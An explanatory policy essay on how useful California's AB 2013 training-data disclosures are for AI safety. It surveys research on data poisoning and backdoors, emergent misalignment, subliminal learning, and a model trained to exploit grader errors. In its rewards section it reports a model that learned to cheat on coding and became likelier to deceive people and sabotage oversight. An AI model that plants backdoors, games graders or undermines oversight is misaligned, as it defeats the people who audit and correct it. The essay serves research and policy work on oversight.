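Data poisoning means planting material where a developer is likely to collect it, so that the model learns something the developer didn't intend. One form creates a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase. Ordinary tests can miss the backdoor because they are unlikely to include that phrase.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor was fairly harmless and made the model write gibberish. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked on models with 600 million to 13 billion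 parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

At an average of 1,680 tokens each, the 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens. The largest models trained on about 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

*420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016*

or 0.00016 per cent. In a corpus the size of Llama 3's, about 15 trillion tokens, the same documents would make up roughly one token in 36 million. Nobody has shown that 250 would be enough there, but the number needed hardly changed over the sizes that Souly and colleagues tested.

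California Civil Code section 3111 lets developers give the number of data points "in general ranges". A range of 10 to 20 trillion tokens spans 10 trillion tokens, about 24 million times the length of the planted text. Even an exact count wouldn't reveal the planted documents, because a reader wouldn't know what the count would have been without them.

A percentage of bad data could be misleading too, because a developer could truthfully report a lower share and have a worse model. In fine-tuning experiments, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones made the backdoor stronger. With the training set's size held constant, the backdoor was strongest when clean and poisoned examples were mixed and nearly absent when all the examples were poisoned.

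It isn't clear how much of this survives in a finished product. Souly and colleagues didn't put their models through realistic post-training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) is more reassuring. There the planted text made models favour one name over another, and after instruction training the smallest models kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the largest under 15 per cent. But the largest had only 1.3 billion parameters, and a preference for a name may fade more easily than a backdoor.

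A summary could still help after someone finds the planted documents. If researchers discovered that a public dataset had contained them for six months, they could tell which models to test from the dataset's name and the date the developer copied it.

### Bad examples on one subject

A careful developer would want to remove planted documents, but in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that data chosen for one narrow purpose can have much wider effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code. The model then started praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

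*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how common the behaviour was.

The most important comparison was with a model trained on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared in that model. A training data summary would describe both datasets as computer code, and could accurately add that both contained security flaws. But the contrast may not hold for every model. When Nadaf repeated the experiment on a smaller open model, the version trained on the course material misbehaved at least as often as the other version.

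*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect well beyond code. The researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and each set made the model misbehave broadly. Subtle mistakes did slightly more damage than obvious ones. The amount of bad data mattered much more than it did for backdoors. When the researchers mixed good and bad answers, misbehaviour appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took three quarters. A developer that checks its post-training data should notice errors on that scale. Further training on only about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misbehaviour.

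### Why the behaviour spreads

Wang and colleagues think the explanation starts in pre-training, when a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad medical advice, so training a model on such advice strengthens the villain's other traits too. They found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The pattern was already more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data were bad, even though the model still passed the researchers' behavioural tests.

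Nadaf's results suggest the same. He found a similar structure in an open model before anyone had trained it on bad examples, and blocking that structure during fine-tuning cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero. But blocking the structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, and he tested only one model.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that bad behaviour spreads to questions that the original model already represents as similar to the training examples, and they reject the idea of a persona. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training data in the model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions that lay further away tended to draw less malicious answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The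 same content also caused much more misbehaviour when the training examples were requests for advice than when they were programming tasks.

On this evidence, the second account predicts more precisely which questions the model will get wrong, while the first better explains why a single internal pattern has so much influence. An outsider with only a summary can't use either account, because both depend on measurements from inside the model.

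AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose whether it used synthetic data, but not whether that data took the form of questions and answers, which can affect how a model behaves. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on web documents with villainous characters and themes of domination. These documents didn't reliably cause broad misbehaviour, but synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did.

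People who can test a model may not need its data at all. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

*Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)*

Here *Φ⁻¹* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and *α* and *β* are numbers fitted for each pair of subjects. The line for medical and DIY advice, for example, was nearly the same for all the models. When the researchers predicted the behaviour of a model they had left out of the calculation, the median *R²* was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery, where 1 is perfect. So a tester who knew how often a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice could estimate how often it would give dangerous DIY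 advice, if someone had already fitted the line.

### Traits that leave no visible trace

In all these experiments, a person who read the training examples would at least have found something wrong with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect, which they called subliminal learning, that such a reader would miss. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists sometimes expressed a love of cats too, although the lists never mentioned them.

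*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats subliminal learning as one of several kinds of "covert influence", in which a model picks up a bias from data that show little or no trace of it to a human reader or an AI judge. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, conclude that a standard audit of the data wouldn't catch it. So even if a developer published its entire dataset instead of a summary, readers could still miss the bias.

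There are good reasons to doubt that this happens often. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they adjusted all the model's parameters. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. Love of cats is a simple trait, and these experiments don't show that a complicated one, such as a willingness to deceive, would pass through numbers as easily.

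If the effect matters in practice, the fact to disclose is which model was the teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains that traits pass most consistently when the teacher and student derive from the same model, although they can pass between different models when the generated data cover a wide range of subjects. A developer can answer "yes" to California's question about synthetic data without naming the teacher. If the developer named it, and researchers later found that the teacher had a hidden bias, they would know which other models to test for that bias.

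The European template already requires developers to name a teacher model that is on the market, and OpenAI named three for GPT-6 Astra. It didn't name its "specialised" models, which is a bigger gap because a model tuned for one internal job may have tendencies that related public models lack. Even a full list of names would leave out the instructions each teacher received, and in Cloud's experiment an instruction was the source of the trait.

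Developers check their data for problems, but training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, as *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed in an October 2026 experiment at Anthropic.

### Rewards and system prompts

Some of the strongest influences on a chatbot aren't data in the ordinary sense, so an accurate summary would leave them out. One is the reward in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores the results. The tasks might count as a dataset under AB 2013, but the scoring rule probably doesn't.

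Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the reasoning model o3-mini on questions about health, law, car maintenance and coding, using one grader that rewarded accurate answers and another that rewarded inaccurate ones. Models trained with the second grader became broadly misaligned in many cases, and some described themselves in their reasoning as a "bad boy" or similar character. A public summary that listed only the questions would not show which grader was used.

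A real developer wouldn't reward wrong answers on purpose but might do so by accident. In another experiment, researchers let a model cheat on real coding problems and collect the reward. The model became more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, though it did not become broadly malicious. Even the developer might not know that its scoring rule rewarded cheating.

The other omission is the system prompt, a set of instructions that a company places before each conversation. In one example, Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers to the test questions with that prompt, but in under 1 per cent with a prompt that called it Qwen, even though the model and its training data were the same in both tests.

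A company can also change a chatbot's system prompt at any time without retraining the model, and a summary of training data could not show that change. In May 2025, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's prompt and then began publishing its prompts.

### Estimating a dataset's effect before training

Defenders of data disclosure can reasonably answer much of this by saying that if the harm is in the data, better tools might find it. Some researchers are trying to predict how a dataset will affect a model before anyone trains on it.

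One approach uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A researcher compares a model's internal activity when instructed to be evil, for example, with its activity when instructed to be kind. The difference is a direction that represents the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists data screening among the uses of these vectors, because a developer can check whether training examples push the model in that direction.

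*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on data with hidden biases. The method runs a model over the dataset, averages its internal activity, and adds that average to the model's activity while it answers test questions. Training on one harmless-looking dataset raised the share of answers naming a panda as the favourite animal from 13 to 30 per cent. The method predicted 26 per cent, while a keyword search and an AI judge both predicted zero.

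The method did less well on other datasets. Training on one of them raised the model's preference for Ronald Reagan from 9 to 98 per cent, but the method predicted only 22 per cent. It also predicted a rise in the model's preference for New York City, but that preference collapsed. The researchers tried a range of settings and took the best result, which a developer couldn't easily do without knowing the answer. Every example in these datasets carried the bias, so the method might work less well on the mixtures that developers use.

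Still, the method took under eight minutes for the panda dataset, compared with 42 minutes to train the model on it. It suits small post-training datasets, but using it requires the training examples and a copy of the model. Persona vectors require both too, as does a method for auditing subliminal data that Hadley and Gultepe consider promising. An outsider could not run any of these methods from a public summary, however detailed. That is a strong argument for giving some outsiders access to the data instead of giving everyone a longer description.

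### The twelve topics as safety information

AB 2013 can still be more useful than it is now, mainly by helping outsiders decide what to test and which models to check when someone reports a problem. The ratings below are judgements based on the experiments described above, and they assume that a developer answers accurately but with only as much detail as the published summaries give. The changes to topics 2 and 9 would need the most care, because explanations are the part of the law most open to a free speech challenge.

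| Topic | Safety value now | What it tells an outsider about safety | Small change that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners (1) | Moderate | Whether the developer trains on users' conversations or public posts, but not which datasets others could inspect | Name the public datasets and the version of each |
| Purpose of the datasets (2) | Low | Which skills the developer wanted | Identify the datasets meant to shape conduct |
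| Number of data points (3) | Very low | Roughly how much data there is, which can't reveal a small harmful part | Count post-training data separately |
| Types of data points (4) | Low | Whether the model learned from text, images or code | List the types for each stage of training |
| Intellectual property (5) | Very low | Almost nothing | None worth making for safety |
| Purchase or licensing (6) | Low | Whether some data came from a supplier instead of the open web | Say which datasets members of the public could have edited |
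| Personal information (7) | Moderate | Whether the model might reveal private details | Answer yes or no, and say whether health records are included |
| Aggregate consumer information (8) | Very low | Almost nothing | None worth making for safety |
| Cleaning and modification (9) | Low | That the developer removed something | Name the specialised subjects removed and any well-known tests found |
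| Collection period (10) | Moderate | How current the model's knowledge is likely to be | Give an end date for each model |
| Dates of first use (11) | Very low | Little, unless a dataset later turns out to be harmful | Link each date to a named dataset and model |
| Synthetic data (12) | Low | That another model may have passed on its habits | Name the models that generated it |

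## Who should receive the details: the public, regulators or auditors?

The tools that can find a hidden bias in training data need the data itself, and no commercial developer is likely to publish that. A law could instead make developers file the details confidentially with a regulator, as the EU does with technical documentation, or open their records to independent auditors who must keep them secret. Both options protect trade secrets better than a detailed public summary. But confidentiality doesn't remove every constitutional problem, and American lawmakers have so far used these options for information about catastrophic risks, not training data.

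### What California and New York already collect

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The law applies to "frontier" developers, which train models with very large amounts of computing power, and places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the catastrophic risks the law covers as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

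*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces these risks, including how it uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. With each new model, it must publish a report that covers the model's intended uses and summarises its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks of using its models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the systems meant to control it.

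A developer can redact trade secrets from the public documents, but it must keep the full version for five years and describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It also can't make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California could add both rules to AB 2013. The first would work much like the marked redactions in contracts that companies file with the SEC.

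Training data isn't on SB 53's list. A developer that removed virology papers from its data might mention this as a way to reduce risk, but it doesn't have to name the subjects it removed or show that the filter worked. The California Legislature cited AB 2013 as a separate, existing duty when it passed SB 53, so it presumably saw no need to ask for the same information twice.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as closely tracking SB 53, with published safety documents but no training data summary. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

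The main difference is the regulator. Developers will report safety incidents to New York's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will have the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk adds that the office can accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of the state's. An office like this could have settled what AB 2013 means by a "data point" without a lawsuit. No one has tested whether the New York office could use its powers to ask about training data.

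### Does confidentiality remove the speech problem?

A company may have a First Amendment complaint even if only an official reads its report. California has already lost two cases in which it argued roughly the opposite.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law on websites and apps that children are likely to use. Before launching a new feature, a business had to write a report on whether it could expose children to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. The Attorney General could demand the report but had to keep it confidential. The court held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional, because it made businesses give opinions on which content harms children and then act as the state's censors. California stressed that the reports would stay secret, but the judges replied that secrecy didn't explain why the state could make companies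 write them at all.

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the Attorney General the names of their major donors. The state promised to keep the names private, but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the forms online. The Court thought that fear of exposure could deter people from supporting a cause, even if only the state was supposed to see their names. It also criticized how little California had used the forms. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, yet the trial judge had found no concrete case in which collecting the forms in advance had helped an investigation.

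Records of training data differ from both kinds of filing. A list of datasets, with their sources, sizes and dates, describes what a company did, and much of it probably exists in the company's files already. The company doesn't have to decide what is harmful or identify the supporters of a political cause. In *NetChoice*, the judges wrote that a duty to measure certain risks and report them to the government might not be a problem. They objected because the risk was children's exposure to speech that the state disliked.

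*Stolfi*, the Oregon drug price case, also helps the state, because it applies strict scrutiny to reports to government only when they force a company to make a political or ideological statement. *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an older Supreme Court case, gives officials even more freedom to demand reports. The Federal Trade Commission had told salt producers to report on how they were obeying an earlier order, and the Court said the request would be lawful even if it came from "nothing more than official curiosity". That case was about searches, not speech, but it contrasts sharply with Judge Bernal's remark about consumer curiosity.

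However, confidentiality would deprive California of one of its best arguments, that the summaries are commercial speech because they inform buyers. A file that only officials can read doesn't inform buyers, so the state would have to rely on the rule for reports to the government, which the Supreme Court may soon reconsider. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the question in the petition is whether a reporting requirement should get only intermediate scrutiny, and pass it, so long as the state wants to correct "information asymmetries" about a product. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, describes compelled reporting as the government "prying into things typically kept private". If the justices agree with that view, confidential filings could be as vulnerable as public ones.

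A confidential version of AB 2013 might not satisfy xAI, since the company supports the drug makers' petition.

The safest confidential filing would consist of records a developer already keeps, such as supplier lists, filter settings and its instructions to teacher models. The regulator could then form its own opinion of the risks. This design also does well against a property claim, because under *Monsanto* the company would have one only if the government broke its promise of secrecy.

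The practical objections are stronger. The leaked donor forms show that confidential filings can leak despite a promise of secrecy, and a database of every leading developer's suppliers and filtering methods would attract better-equipped thieves than a list of charity donors. The agency that receives the filings also needs staff who can review them, and SB 53 sends its confidential reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes.

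### What auditors can find, and who controls them

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) provides some of the best evidence for letting outsiders inspect training data. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the known errors of automated graders, so that it would write what a flawed grader rates highly instead of what a user wants. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer can, and it failed.

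The experiment involved one model with one planted flaw, and a keyword search could find the documents that the researchers had used to teach the model about the graders' errors. A real problem might leave less obvious evidence. But a training data summary like those developers publish for California would have given the fourth team almost no help.

Two developers have recently given auditors access voluntarily. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access much like that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), published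 in November, announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Neither METR's access to Anthropic nor OpenAI's arrangement with its assessors is specifically about training data. METR's access may be broad enough to include it, but OpenAI's assessors can examine it only if the scope they agreed with the company allows it. The public therefore can't rely on either arrangement to check a company's training data summary.

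A company can also narrow or end a voluntary arrangement. In September, before either announcement, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that companies' commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

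Who hires the auditors can affect what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution. Judging a dataset is harder than measuring smoke, so an auditor of AI companies who wanted to please a client would find it even easier to do so.

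A mandatory audit would raise few speech problems, since a company that opens its files says little of its own. Requiring the company to publish the auditor's opinions under its own name would raise those problems again. Inspections also face the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that hotels had to show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to take an objection to a neutral official before facing a penalty. A law on data audits would need to give companies that chance.

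The table compares the three designs. Its ratings are judgements because no court seems to have ruled on a mandatory filing or audit of training data.

| | Public summary | Confidential filing | Independent inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from a speech claim | Moderate, and higher for explanations | Low for existing records, high for opinions about content | Low, unless the company must publish the findings |
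| Risk from a property claim | Low for general answers, high for the names of unusual suppliers | Low while the agency keeps the secret | Low if auditors can't pass secrets to rivals |
| Problems it can reveal | Use of a public dataset that others know to be harmful | Missing filters, unnamed teacher models and false public summaries | Biases in the examples themselves |
| Main weakness | Too general to show how a model will behave | Depends on a regulator with enough expert staff | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor |

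A legislature can require disclosure to more than one of these groups. An auditor could confirm that a public summary is accurate without revealing anything else, which would give AB 2013 the outside check it lacks.

### What a win for xAI would do to other laws

If xAI wins, the risk to the three laws that Transformer names (SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) would depend on the court's reasons.

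The worst outcome for the public documents that SB 53 requires would be a ruling that commercial speech covers only offers to sell something, because they would then face strict scrutiny. They are in some ways easier to challenge than the disclosures under AB 2013, because a developer has to judge how its model might cause a catastrophe and explain what it would do about it. In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit treated companies' predictions about climate risk as opinions and applied strict scrutiny. SB 53 could therefore be vulnerable even if xAI loses its challenge to AB 2013.

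California could reasonably reply that, according to the Assembly's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company that describes its own safety procedures is closer to a platform publishing its terms of service, which the court in *X Corp.* thought might be commercial speech. It is also hard to call the risk of a disaster that kills 50 people an ideological question. But SB 53 also requires a developer that changes its framework to publish a justification, and a list of datasets contains nothing like that.

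A win for challengers on property grounds would do much less damage to mandatory disclosure. Sokhansanj describes SB 53's redactions, and its limits on what the government can publish, as a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of takings claims, but he concedes that they may make the law somewhat less transparent. A ruling that AB 2013 is too vague would mostly concern that law's wording.

The damage would also be limited geographically, because a Ninth Circuit decision doesn't bind federal judges in New York or Illinois. New York is in the Second Circuit, which in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001) upheld a Vermont law requiring labels on products that contain mercury, even though the labels weren't meant to correct misleading advertising. Judges there could decline to follow a ruling for xAI, but they would have to follow a Supreme Court decision in the Oregon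 case, so the Oregon case is the greater threat to laws outside the West.

Even unsuccessful lawsuits can disrupt transparency laws. Rashkovich told Transformer that if companies keep asking for preliminary injunctions, these laws could stop and start unpredictably while AI systems become more capable.

### How Colorado retreated

Colorado changed its law before any court ruled on xAI's objections. The state's AI Act of 2024 dealt with algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The act would have required developers of these "high-risk" systems to disclose information about them and reduce the risks. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026) reports that xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression. This argument is broader than the one in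 California. If judges accepted it, a state could face a First Amendment challenge whenever it regulated what a model does, not only when it required disclosure.

On 24 April the federal Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It based its argument on equal protection rather than free speech. It argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races or sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. The same day, Colorado and xAI agreed that xAI would wait to seek an injunction until the state had finished writing its rules, according to Rocky Mountain Voice.

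Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed the act by July. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), the replacement bill, before it passed, dropped mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moved the start date to January 2027. xAI's lawsuit probably added to the pressure for repeal, but it wasn't the only reason, because the original law's sponsor was already discussing a replacement draft in March.

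### Could Washington override the state laws?

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on most commercial subjects. In December 2025 President Donald Trump acted without Congress, signing an executive order that directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that make AI companies disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. xAI describes AB 2013 in almost exactly those terms. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the administration has had to rely on lawsuits, pressure and proposals to Congress.

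The law firm Barnes & Thornburg sees the Colorado intervention and a national legislative framework that the administration released in March 2026 as parts of the same policy. In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act could be another target.

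The threat that Congress would override state AI laws grew and then receded. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The override applied to laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), so it might well have suspended AB 2013, which covers the data that companies use in development. A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By then, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

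The three main bills before Congress in early December would all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They differ on who should look inside the companies:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Trahan's revised version, relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
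- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also relies on independent organisations, but developers would need approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally.

All three mainly concern testing models, so none is an obvious substitute for a training data summary. Evaluators working inside a company would be well placed to examine its data, but only if the law or the regulator gave them the right to see it.

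None of the bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
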